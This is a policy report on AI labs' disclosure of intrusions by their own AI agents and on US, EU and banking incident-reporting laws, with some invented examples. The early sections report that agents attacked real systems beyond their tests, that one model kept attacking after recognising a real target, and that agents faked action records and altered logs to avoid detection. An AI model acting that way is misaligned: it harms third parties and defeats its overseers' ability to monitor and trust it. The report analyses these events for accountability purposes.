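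It is unclear whether OpenAI itself then told any agency. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked the company in August, and complained on 2 September that its reply named no agency or law enforcement body. Blunt Rochester asked Meta the same question. Anthropic's July post mentions METR, Irregular and the victims, but no government office.

Any of the three laboratories may have briefed officials in confidence, as Anthropic had in the spring. But victims and owners of similar systems could not tell from Anthropic's post whether it had done so again in July. In August, according to DiMolfetta, former officials warned that autonomous agents might break into government systems by accident. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its models may have targeted government systems.

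### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI faced the same decisions as the companies when models it was testing went beyond their task. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it stopped all related tests. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, which a maintainer spotted and rejected.

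AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing, and the two worked together to inform the users the agent had contacted. The report does not give the date. AISI notified OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions, on 3 August, six days after the discovery. AISI published its account on 4 August, as Cyber Daily reported. On 23 October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took the other 17 actions, had behaved as it did.

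The institute took a week from discovery to publication, close to Anthropic's six days in July, though it had the advantage of catching the activity while it was still going on. Its handling of the case suggests that a public body with no commercial reason to delay will take about a week to investigate, notify the people involved and write an account. The difficulty of the work therefore does not easily explain why OpenAI took at least 29 days to send a single email to Services Australia, although OpenAI was searching billions of runs at the time and may have found other cases it considered more urgent.

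### Legal duties and sanctions

No law clearly required any of the disclosures. Neither Anthropic's July post nor OpenAI's notice of 4 August cites a law requiring it. The US cyber incident reporting law was not yet in effect, and would in any case have bound only the victims. Other data breach laws also place the duty on the victim, which is reflected in Hugging Face's promise, as the victim, to contact affected customers and partners "as required".

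California's AI statute was already in force, with a 15-day deadline for most reports. Most of its categories require more severe harm than anyone has reported. The category for a model that deceives its developer to escape control comes closer to applying. Casar wrote that outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. That might have obliged OpenAI to report to the state, but it is not public whether OpenAI did so or thought it had to.

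Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger, but the reporting duty it proposes would still not cover most of these events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only for a short list of events, including ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happen outside "structured testing". That exemption makes sense for tests that stay in the laboratory, but these tests did not stay there. The drafters had finished their text before Hugging Face disclosed anything.

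No fine or prosecution over any of the intrusions is publicly known. Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement could in principle have led to one, but its chief executive said the company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", which matters because computer crimes usually require intent. In Australia, Albanese set up a task force to consider law enforcement and legislative steps, and the government is planning an AI safety law for 2027. The letters from Casar and Blunt Rochester set deadlines for answers but carried no penalty for missing them.

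### Good faith and control of the account

Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence that a company can act in good faith without a legal duty. The victims had not noticed the intrusions, no journalist was known to be asking about them, and Anthropic could have kept the results of the review private. It published them within a week, admitted that one model had kept attacking after recognising that the target was real, and urged other laboratories to check their own records. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reported that Anthropic later found another case and disclosed it too.

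Anthropic wrote its account of the intrusions in its own favour. It described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. Both points are reasonable, but readers could judge them only from the facts Anthropic chose to include. The company planned to give METR access to all the transcripts, which would let an outsider check the account.

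OpenAI quickly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion but was slow to explain it. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after the announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and AI executives were publicly demanding more details. According to Forlini (2026), Hugging Face had published an in-depth account by 29 July, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for a quick release of the company's latest model, so the timing of bad news had commercial consequences.

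The August report was far more candid. It disclosed the missed alerts, which embarrassed OpenAI and which outsiders could not have discovered unaided. Casar objected to what outsiders still could not see. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had six days of supervised access to OpenAI's records, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the agents' first escapes to the internet in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Casar also wanted the logs, which OpenAI did not release.

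OpenAI's reply to Casar on 31 August mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not describe them or say how many there were. By then, its security team had known about the June intrusion in Australia for at least 19 days, and Services Australia would not hear about it for another ten. OpenAI had a sound reason not to tell a congressman publicly about an unrepaired flaw in somebody else's system, but because the flaw was unrepaired, it should also have contacted the system's owner at once.

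Journalists made two of the cases public. The Information reported the Meta intrusion before Meta confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reportedly declined to disclose the wiki case, which Reuters revealed in September. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) dates the case to May, and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

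OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki case as misalignment, not as a security breach. It conceded that the two are increasingly hard to tell apart and is developing new rules for disclosure. The distinction may be useful to researchers, but the wiki's owner had thousands of unwanted posts either way. The intervals in the table probably make the laboratories look quicker to disclose than they were, because the table includes only cases that somebody decided to disclose or that a reporter uncovered. It would omit any intrusion that a company had classed as a research problem and told nobody about.

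## Cybersecurity laws that require incident and vulnerability reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta largely decided for themselves when to disclose their models' intrusions, but a European power company that suffers a serious intrusion must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Congress passed a similar law for American infrastructure owners in 2022, though most still have no duty under it. Laws of this kind are the obvious place to look for a duty that might have covered Claude Mythos Preview.

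### The American law on critical infrastructure

The US government long relied on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily. Then hackers broke into federal agencies by inserting their own code into updates from the software company SolarWinds, and in 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. Concern about such attacks led to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of March 2022, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

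Congress left CISA to define who must report. CISA's proposed rule would cover any organisation in 16 critical sectors that exceeds the government's size limit for a small business. It would also cover some organisations of any size, including certain hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, quotes an estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule might cover a large AI developer.

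A covered organisation must report a covered incident to CISA within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" the incident occurred, according to the Act's text in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. CISA may not require the report sooner. The organisation must also report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was not a covered incident. It must send CISA significant new information until it has resolved the incident.

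Congress set a minimum for what CISA can count as a covered incident. The attack must cause harm such as a substantial loss of data or service, a serious effect on the safety of operational systems, or a disruption of business. A break-in that the owner requested in good faith does not count, so a company can hire testers to attack its network without having to report them. The report must describe the affected systems, the flaws that the attackers used, their methods and the defences in place, as far as the organisation knows them. Owners of other systems would need much the same information to protect themselves.

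CISA enforces the duty to report mainly through subpoenas. If the agency's director has reason to believe that an organisation has failed to report, the director can ask it for information. If the organisation hasn't answered adequately after 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena and ask the attorney general to enforce it in court. A judge can punish continued refusal as contempt. The enforcement section in GovInfo's text contains no fine for a late report, and it exempts state and local governments. A town that runs its own waterworks could therefore be required to report an incident without facing a subpoena if it didn't.

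Organisations that report get strong protection. Officials cannot release the report under freedom of information laws, and regulators generally cannot punish a company using information obtained solely from its report to CISA. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report, and neither the report nor documents written solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in court. A company that waits for a subpoena risks losing some of this protection, because the Act lets CISA pass the subpoenaed information to prosecutors and regulators, according to the text on GovInfo.

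An injured customer could still sue over the incident and demand the company's ordinary emails and logs, which the proposed rule would require the company to keep for two years. Ovais Rehman Shah expected officials to resist writing a summary of a meeting like the Treasury's with the bank chiefs in April 2026, because opposing lawyers could demand it. CIRCIA is a good reply to that worry, since Congress required a dated document while keeping it out of court.

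### From the 2022 Act to White House review

These duties do not yet bind any private infrastructure owner. Congress gave CISA 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finish it. CISA published the proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks late, so the final rule was due in October 2025. It missed that deadline and a later target of May 2026. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, caused some of the delay, and the agency also spent time discussing the rule with the industries it would cover.

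CISA sent the final rule to the White House Office of Management and Budget on 1 October 2026, without publishing the text. The following week, the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the office had cleared many final rules within a few weeks. The CISA rule was still pending on 10 November, when Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

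CISA does not appear to have published the rule by early December. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that on 7 December the White House told regulators to look for ways to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily. More than four and a half years after the Act, the government was still asking companies to volunteer some of the information that Congress had meant to require. The launch of Mythos Preview, the intrusions by laboratories' models and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks all happened while the rule was unfinished.

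### The European Union's reporting deadlines

The EU has two laws that require these reports, one for organisations that run important services and one for companies that make digital products. The first, NIS2, is a directive adopted in 2022, so each member state has to write it into national law. It applies to "essential" and "important" entities in sectors such as energy, health and water. Article 23 requires them to report any significant incident to the national authority or to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public team that helps organisations deal with attacks. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after a month.

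An incident is significant if it has caused, or "is capable of causing", severe disruption or financial loss, or if it could do considerable damage to other people, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This is broader than the American test. A Dutch water company that found an intruder in its pump controls might have to report it before any pump stopped, while an American company in the same position might not yet have a covered incident.

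The authority must also reply to the company, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning. The reply should include initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage, according to Advisera's *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 23*. Failing to report is riskier for a company than under the American law. The directive's text on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's official legal database, classes a failure to notify a significant incident as a serious infringement. Authorities can impose fines, and if an essential entity outside government keeps defying an order to report, they can seek to bar its chief executive temporarily from managing it.

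The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required them to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. They must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security by the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, with a final report due a month after the 72-hour report. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that the duties extend to organisations that support open-source software, to the extent that they help develop it.

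A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission, according to *What must be reported*, an independent guide to the regulation. A manufacturer that finds and fixes a flaw before anyone attacks does not have to report it under Article 14. AI agents could make the definition harder to apply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of JFrog's software inside OpenAI during testing. If this had happened after 11 September, JFrog might have had to decide whether an agent with no human attacker behind it was a "malicious actor".

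The deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the problem, whatever the source. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that a customer complaint or a news report is enough, but manufacturers do not have to search their old products for signs of attack.

| | CIRCIA (US) | NIS2 (EU) | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Infrastructure owners above a size limit, and some others | Essential and important entities | Manufacturers of digital products |
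| Trigger | Covered incident or ransom payment | Significant incident | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident |
| First report | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Second report | Prompt updates | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | No fixed date | One month | 14 days after a remedy is available; one month after the second report for incidents |
| Must the reporter warn users? | No | Where appropriate | Yes, those affected |
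| Status in early December 2026 | Awaiting the final rule | Applies through national laws | Reporting duties apply |

### Onward warning to users

CIRCIA makes CISA responsible for warning others. The agency must immediately review each report and, where applicable, use it to send "appropriate stakeholders" defensive measures and technical signs of the attack, without identifying the victim. Congress set no deadline in hours for sending these warnings. The Act does not require the attacked company to tell its customers or other companies in its sector.

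Under NIS2, an organisation that has been attacked must also, where appropriate, notify its customers without undue delay of a significant incident that is likely to affect its service, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. If customers may be exposed to a significant cyber threat, it must tell them how to protect themselves and, where appropriate, what the threat is. An authority can order it to do this. "Where appropriate" leaves a lot of room for judgement, so a company worried about its reputation may decide not to tell customers.

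The Cyber Resilience Act has the firmest duty to warn users. The manufacturer must tell affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the vulnerability or incident and any steps they can take. If it doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT may warn them itself, according to the text on EUR-Lex. This would help a small waterworks that uses pump controllers and other products made by other companies. It could hear about an attack on another waterworks from the manufacturer without having contacts in government. However, the regulation doesn't set a deadline in hours for warning users, so the authorities could know about a flaw some time before the people exposed to it.

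### Secrecy before a fix exists

Every additional person who knows about an unrepaired flaw could leak it. Security researchers manage this risk through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, usually with enough detail to reproduce the attack. The maker confirms the flaw, prepares a patch and agrees on a publication date with the finder. If several products share the faulty code, a coordinator such as a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) may bring their makers together, since a patch for one product would reveal the flaw in the others. Many finders also set a deadline after which they will publish whether or not a patch is ready, because the maker could otherwise put off the repair for years.

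The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers deal privately with a flaw that nobody has exploited. Once an attacker has used it, the maker may have to send the 24-hour warning before a patch exists. The CSIRT that receives the warning normally forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional circumstances it may delay this for as long as strictly necessary, including while coordinated disclosure is under way. The reports go through a single platform run by ENISA, which was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). This is a good reason for caution, and the guide *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the resulting store of unfixed flaws "an extraordinary target".

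A case in October 2026 showed how quickly secrecy about software flaws can fail. Researchers audited PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, with the help of OpenAI and Google models. They reported two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before sites were patched, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

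An owner who hears about a flaw before a patch is available can do little except restrict the system or take it offline, so even a false alarm can be disruptive. The leak still helped owners who could act on it, probably the larger ones with staff who follow security news at all hours. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that there were no reports of mass exploitation. It is hard to tell whether the precautions prevented mass attacks or the attackers were just slow.

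Publicly describing the PHP flaws would have shown attackers where to look, but a general warning about a capability jump, like the water sector's notice in April, does not point them to specific flaws.

### What compulsory reports reveal

Japan requires companies to report certain data breaches to its privacy regulator. In the first 16 days of October 2026, the regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate in October was more than seven times the spring rate.

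If reporting were voluntary, a regulator could not conclude much from such a rise, because companies might just have become more willing to report. A standing duty to report makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since publicity about attacks can remind companies of their obligations. The count is also a limited measure of danger, because one break-in at a shared supplier could produce dozens of reports, and a small leak counts as much as a large one. Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not show how many.

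Even so, Japan had figures that pointed to trouble by mid-October, more than five weeks before the British cyber centre and the FBI warned the public. Those agencies may have had good private information much earlier. But CISA had no comparable count for American infrastructure, because private owners did not have to report to it. Reports required by law can reveal a wave of attacks after the first victims have been harmed, but the Japanese regulator could not have learned from them in the spring that one was coming.

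### Duplicate reports and limited capacity

Companies complain that they have to report the same attack several times. A utility may have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's account of a panel held by the Government Accountability Office. Banks also have their own notice rules. The largest category of companies that CIRCIA's proposed rule would cover is the roughly 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Pentagon.

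The complaint is fair, because the people who fill in the forms are often the ones who should be dealing with the attack. Congress anticipated this and exempted a company from reporting to CISA if it must give another agency substantially similar information within a similar time, provided that the two agencies have agreed to share reports. The other agency then has 24 hours to pass the report on. A company whose regulator has not signed such an agreement must still report twice. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

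European governments are responding to similar complaints. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October the member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the EU's data protection and cyber reporting rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) noted fears that the wider package could weaken privacy protections. The Cyber Resilience Act already lets a manufacturer file each report once for the whole EU.

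The shortage of people to read the reports may be harder to fix. CISA, already short of staff, would have to review reports from up to 316,000 organisations "immediately". If it fell behind, owners would have to report without getting the warnings that are supposed to justify reporting. A 72-hour deadline does little to help other owners if nobody reads the report for another week. Services Australia, for example, took more than a day to notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion.

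Limited capacity would particularly delay a warning about a new model, because both European laws allow authorities to process mandatory reports before voluntary ones. That order is sensible when a hospital is under attack, but a developer's voluntary warning about an ability that nobody has yet misused would probably be among the last reports they handle.

### A capable model without an intrusion

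Even if all three laws had been fully in force and had covered Anthropic when it discovered what Mythos Preview could do, the company would almost certainly not have had to report the model's abilities to any government.

CIRCIA would not have applied, because tests in sealed containers are not incidents under the definitions in GovInfo's text. The authorised exercise on classified government networks would not have counted either, assuming the networks' owners requested it.

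The Cyber Resilience Act places the duty to report a flaw on the maker of the product, and the duty applies only after a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Mythos Preview found thousands of real flaws in widely used products, but discovery alone does not trigger this duty. Mozilla, for example, could have repaired the Firefox flaws that the model found without sending the authorities an Article 14 report on any that attackers had not used.

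NIS2 comes closest, because its provision on significant cyber threats applies even if no attack has taken place. A lawyer could argue that a model able to find flaws in every major operating system is such a threat. The drafters probably had in mind something like a criminal campaign against a particular service, so a regulator might well disagree. Even if the argument succeeded, Anthropic would have had to warn only the users of its own services, and not, for example, a waterworks that was not a customer.

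Anthropic could have voluntarily notified European authorities under Article 30 of NIS2, which allows any organisation, even one outside the directive's scope, to report a cyber threat. It is not public whether Anthropic did so. The authorities must keep the information confidential, and the report cannot create new obligations for the sender. In the United States, CIRCIA's protection for voluntary reports covers only cyber incidents and ransom payments, so it would not protect a developer that described a model's abilities. A separate federal programme that protects information about critical infrastructure might cover some of what the developer disclosed.

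In the invented case of Tarn Labs and Millbrook Water, the first compulsory report would come in July, after the intruder had shut down Millbrook's pumps. If the final American rule covered Millbrook, the utility would have 72 hours to report the attack to CISA. If the intruder had exploited a flaw in controllers also sold in Europe, the manufacturer would have to alert the European authorities within 24 hours of learning of the attack, and would also have to warn affected users. Because only the attack would trigger these reports, other waterworks with the same controllers might get their first warning four months after Tarn's test.

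## Financial rules that require banks and their suppliers to give notice

Since May 2022, American banks have had to report serious computer failures to their regulators. The rule requiring this was in force while CISA's rule for other infrastructure was still unfinished. It also requires suppliers to warn the banks they serve, so a small bank should hear about trouble at a company it depends on even if it has no contacts in government.

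### Why regulators replaced informal notice

Before the rule, banks often reported serious incidents to their regulators voluntarily. Federal law did not generally require prompt reports, according to a 2021 Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) memo to its board, *Computer-Security Incident Notification*. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

Banks had to report suspected crimes under the Bank Secrecy Act, and unauthorised access to sensitive customer information under guidance based on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law. That guidance did not apply if ransomware locked a bank's systems without exposing customer data. Crowell & Moring's *Newly Proposed Cyber Reporting Rules for Banking Organizations* adds that these laws set no direct deadlines for reporting cyber incidents. Regulators could examine a bank's suppliers under the Bank Service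 Company Act, but that Act did not require notification either, according to Risk.net's *US regulators seek to tighten cyber incident reporting*.

In November 2021 the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled these gaps with *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*. In it, they argued that a regulator who hears of an incident early can tell whether it is isolated or one of many. The regulator can then warn other banks, and may be able to prevent a run on deposits.

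Ovais Rehman Shah's essay on Notice & Comment cites this rule as a precedent for formalising AI briefings such as the bank chiefs' meeting of April 2026. Shah writes that the rule grew out of years of informal coordination. The rulemaking record largely supports this, since the agencies described the rule as mostly formalising an existing process. They complained that the existing standards left out some serious incidents and did not always result in timely notice.

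Some commenters wanted to let contracts govern how suppliers notify banks, and many contracts already had a clause on incidents. The agencies thought notice was important enough to require separately, with a duty that would be consistent and enforceable whatever the contract said. One commenter worried that community banks might have little power when renegotiating contracts with their suppliers. A small bank that asked an AI developer for early notice of a new model's abilities would be in an even weaker position.

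### What a bank and its supplier must report

A bank must tell its main federal regulator about a "notification incident" as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. A notification incident is one that has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, a business line whose failure would cost the bank material revenue, profit or value, operations that matter to the country's financial stability, or the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers. The cause can be an attack, a failed upgrade or a mistake by an employee.

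Some commenters asked for 48 or 72 hours, and one wanted at least five business days for banks with less than $20 billion in assets. The agencies kept the 36-hour limit because the notice requires so little. A bank can email or call, and need only say that a notification incident has occurred. The agencies also said they generally did not expect to punish a bank that gave notice by mistake, which should encourage managers to report when they are unsure.

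The proposed rule defined a computer-security incident to include "potential harm" to a system, and would have required notice if the incident "could" materially disrupt the bank. Commenters feared that banks would have to track and report huge numbers of trivial events. The agencies therefore replaced "could" with "reasonably likely to" and limited the definition to actual harm to a system or the information in it, which excludes near misses that cause no such harm.

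A supplier must notify each affected bank as soon as possible after determining that an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, its service for four or more hours. It must contact a person or address that the bank has chosen in advance. If the bank has not chosen one, the supplier must contact the bank's chief executive and chief information officer, or two people with comparable responsibilities. The agencies rejected a 36- or 72-hour limit for suppliers because they thought a bank should not have to wait that long.

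The supplier does not have to work out how badly the incident affects each bank or notify the regulators. This division makes sense because the supplier knows what has broken but not which of a bank's customers need it. However, a supplier that serves hundreds of banks may have to contact all of them before any regulator learns how far the problem has spread.

### Disclosure to investors and the European reports

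Publicly traded companies, including banks, must also inform investors. Under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, a form for announcing major events, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* says the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company. The company must amend the filing to add any details that were unavailable at first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*.

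Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* notes that the SEC also lets companies delay disclosing a cybersecurity incident. A company cannot decide on its own to delay for security reasons; the attorney general must determine that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notify the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it.

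The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 19 of the Act and the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2025/301, a firm sends its national authority three reports on a major incident:

- The initial notification is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies it as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision.
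- The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification.
- The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

The firm must also inform its clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests. The American 36-hour rule does not require banks to tell their customers.

### One failure under four rules

Millbrook Community Bank is an invented bank in the same town as Millbrook Water. It keeps its accounts on servers run by Larch Cloud, an invented supplier. At 09:00 on a Monday an intruder encrypts the servers, and the bank's customers can no longer see their balances or make payments.

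At 11:00 Larch's engineers conclude that the service will not return before evening. Because they expect the disruption to last more than four hours, they now have to warn the bank as soon as possible, and may not wait until 13:00 to see whether it does. They telephone at 11:20. Millbrook's managers already know that the service is down, but they learn from the call why it is down and that it won't be back that afternoon.

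At 15:00 the managers determine that the failure is a notification incident. They must tell the bank's regulator by 03:00 on Wednesday. If Millbrook's shares are publicly traded and its executives decide on Wednesday that the incident is material, the bank must file a Form 8-K by the following Tuesday.

A small bank in Dublin that also uses Larch would have less time. If it became aware of the failure at 09:00 and classified it as major at 15:00, its initial notification would be due by 19:00 that day.

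| Who gives notice | To whom | What starts the clock | Start in the example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch Cloud | Each affected US bank | Determining that a disruption of four hours or more is likely | Monday 11:00 | As soon as possible |
| Millbrook Community Bank | Its federal regulator | Determining that a notification incident has occurred | Monday 15:00 | Wednesday 03:00 |
| Millbrook, if publicly traded | Investors, through the SEC | Determining that the incident is material | Wednesday | The following Tuesday |
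| The Dublin bank | Its national authority | Classifying the incident as major, with a limit running from awareness | Monday 15:00 | Monday 19:00 |

If the American deadline ran from discovery, Millbrook's notice would be due at 21:00 on Tuesday, only six hours sooner. The difference is small because the managers decided quickly. If they had debated until 15:00 on Friday, the notice would not have been due until 03:00 on Sunday, almost six days after the failure. The bank's regulator could object that they took too long, since the agencies expect a bank to decide within "a reasonable amount of time", but they set no limit in hours.

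The agencies had a good reason for this choice. A bank usually cannot tell at once how serious a problem is, especially at night or on a weekend, and if the clock started at discovery, banks would send many notices about glitches that staff fix within the hour. But the organisation with the most to lose from reporting decides when its own deadline starts. The American law on critical infrastructure reduces this problem by starting its 72 hours when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, so CISA could argue that a reasonable company would have believed it sooner. DORA reduces it with a limit that runs from when the firm becomes aware of the incident, although a late classification weakens that limit.

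This choice would matter more for a duty to report a capability jump. Customers soon complain about a bank outage, so the bank's managers cannot put off a decision for long. An unexpectedly good result in a private test draws no complaints, so Tarn Labs, the invented AI developer, could still have been discussing its March result in May.

### How well the rules have worked

When the agencies wrote the 36-hour rule, they expected about 150 notices a year. They supervised about 5,000 depository institutions, as well as holding companies and other firms. They estimated that each notice would cost no more than $600, even at a generous hourly wage. The notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many were late or uninformative.

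SEC filings are public, so anyone can judge them. From December 2023 to early 2025, 54 companies made 80 filings about cybersecurity incidents, including 26 under Item 1.05, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. Greenberg Traurig found that companies increasingly used Item 8.01, a voluntary category with no deadline, to disclose incidents they considered immaterial. SEC guidance encouraged this change, which makes Item 1.05 filings a clearer signal of serious incidents.

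Companies can also disclose an incident early without committing themselves to a final view of it. The filings guide *Cybersecurity Incidents* cites Upbound Group, which disclosed incidents under Item 8.01 in 2026, described them as "not material" on the facts so far, and promised to reassess. River Financial Corp, a bank holding company, filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and then amended the filing three times. An investor who read only the first version would have missed what the company learned later. A short deadline makes some vagueness unavoidable, but a company that waited for complete information would tell investors nothing in the meantime.

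Enforcement has weakened. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds and the company's chief information security officer over their cybersecurity disclosures, according to uinat.pages.dev's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*. The disputed statements predated Item 1.05, so the outcome did not settle how a court would treat a late filing under that rule. It may still have led companies to think the SEC was less likely to sue them.

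Banks want the SEC to go further and rescind Item 1.05 altogether. The SEC's file of *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) concerns a request to do so. On 10 April 2026, three days after the meeting at the Treasury, five financial trade associations repeated the request in a letter that Gharia (2026) summarises in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. Failing that, they wanted the SEC to narrow the rule and protect companies that make forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. The small banks' association, ICBA (2026), says the disclosure rules burden community banks disproportionately and could give attackers a roadmap.

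The worry about attackers is reasonable while an intruder is still inside a bank's network, but it is less persuasive once the bank has removed the intruder. Customers or investors may then have no way to learn what happened unless the bank discloses it. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the same groups asked Congress to keep a law that lets companies share threat information in confidence. Their position is consistent if reports are meant to help other defenders, who can use a confidential warning, but such a warning does little for shareholders or depositors.

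The supplier duty has not solved small banks' difficulties with core providers, the companies that run their central account systems. On 11 September 2026, bank and credit union regulators proposed closer supervision of these companies. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the regulators found core providers were sometimes not very transparent and could disrupt banks' efforts to check suppliers. These complaints concern the whole relationship and do not show that providers are ignoring the duty to report outages. They suggest that a bank may hear promptly that a service has failed but still struggle to find out how safe it was beforehand.

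Regulators have been slower to bind themselves. In July 2026 they promised to tell banks within 72 hours if the banks' data was compromised while regulators held it. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts this promise, made in an unenforceable memo, with the banks' own binding 36-hour duty. An official who receives a developer's secret test results would also hold information that attackers want, so a law requiring developers to share those results could set a deadline for the official to report a leak.

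### Confidential supervision

Bank supervision combines the secrecy of a private briefing with written findings and legal powers. Examiners inspect a bank's systems and records and write a confidential report on the weaknesses they find. The bank's directors have to respond. If the bank does not correct a serious problem, the regulator can order it to. The public may never hear about the weakness, but the bank and the regulator both have a written record of what the examiners found and when.

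The bank generally cannot pass the findings on without permission. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* describes changes to these secrecy rules that the two agencies proposed in 2026. The FDIC had not significantly revised its rules for 30 years. The OCC's proposal would remove references to possible criminal referrals for unauthorised disclosure, which shows how strictly it had guarded this information. This secrecy protects a bank from rumours that could start a run, but it can also stop the bank from warning another bank about a weakness they share, unless the regulator agrees or issues its own warning.

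Notices under the 36-hour rule get similar protection, although the agencies must consider freedom of information requests case by case. The notices may leave less of a record than an examination does, because the rule imposes no recordkeeping requirements and a bank that telephones its regulator does not have to keep a note of the call. A duty for AI developers could also allow a simple first call but require written confirmation a few days later.

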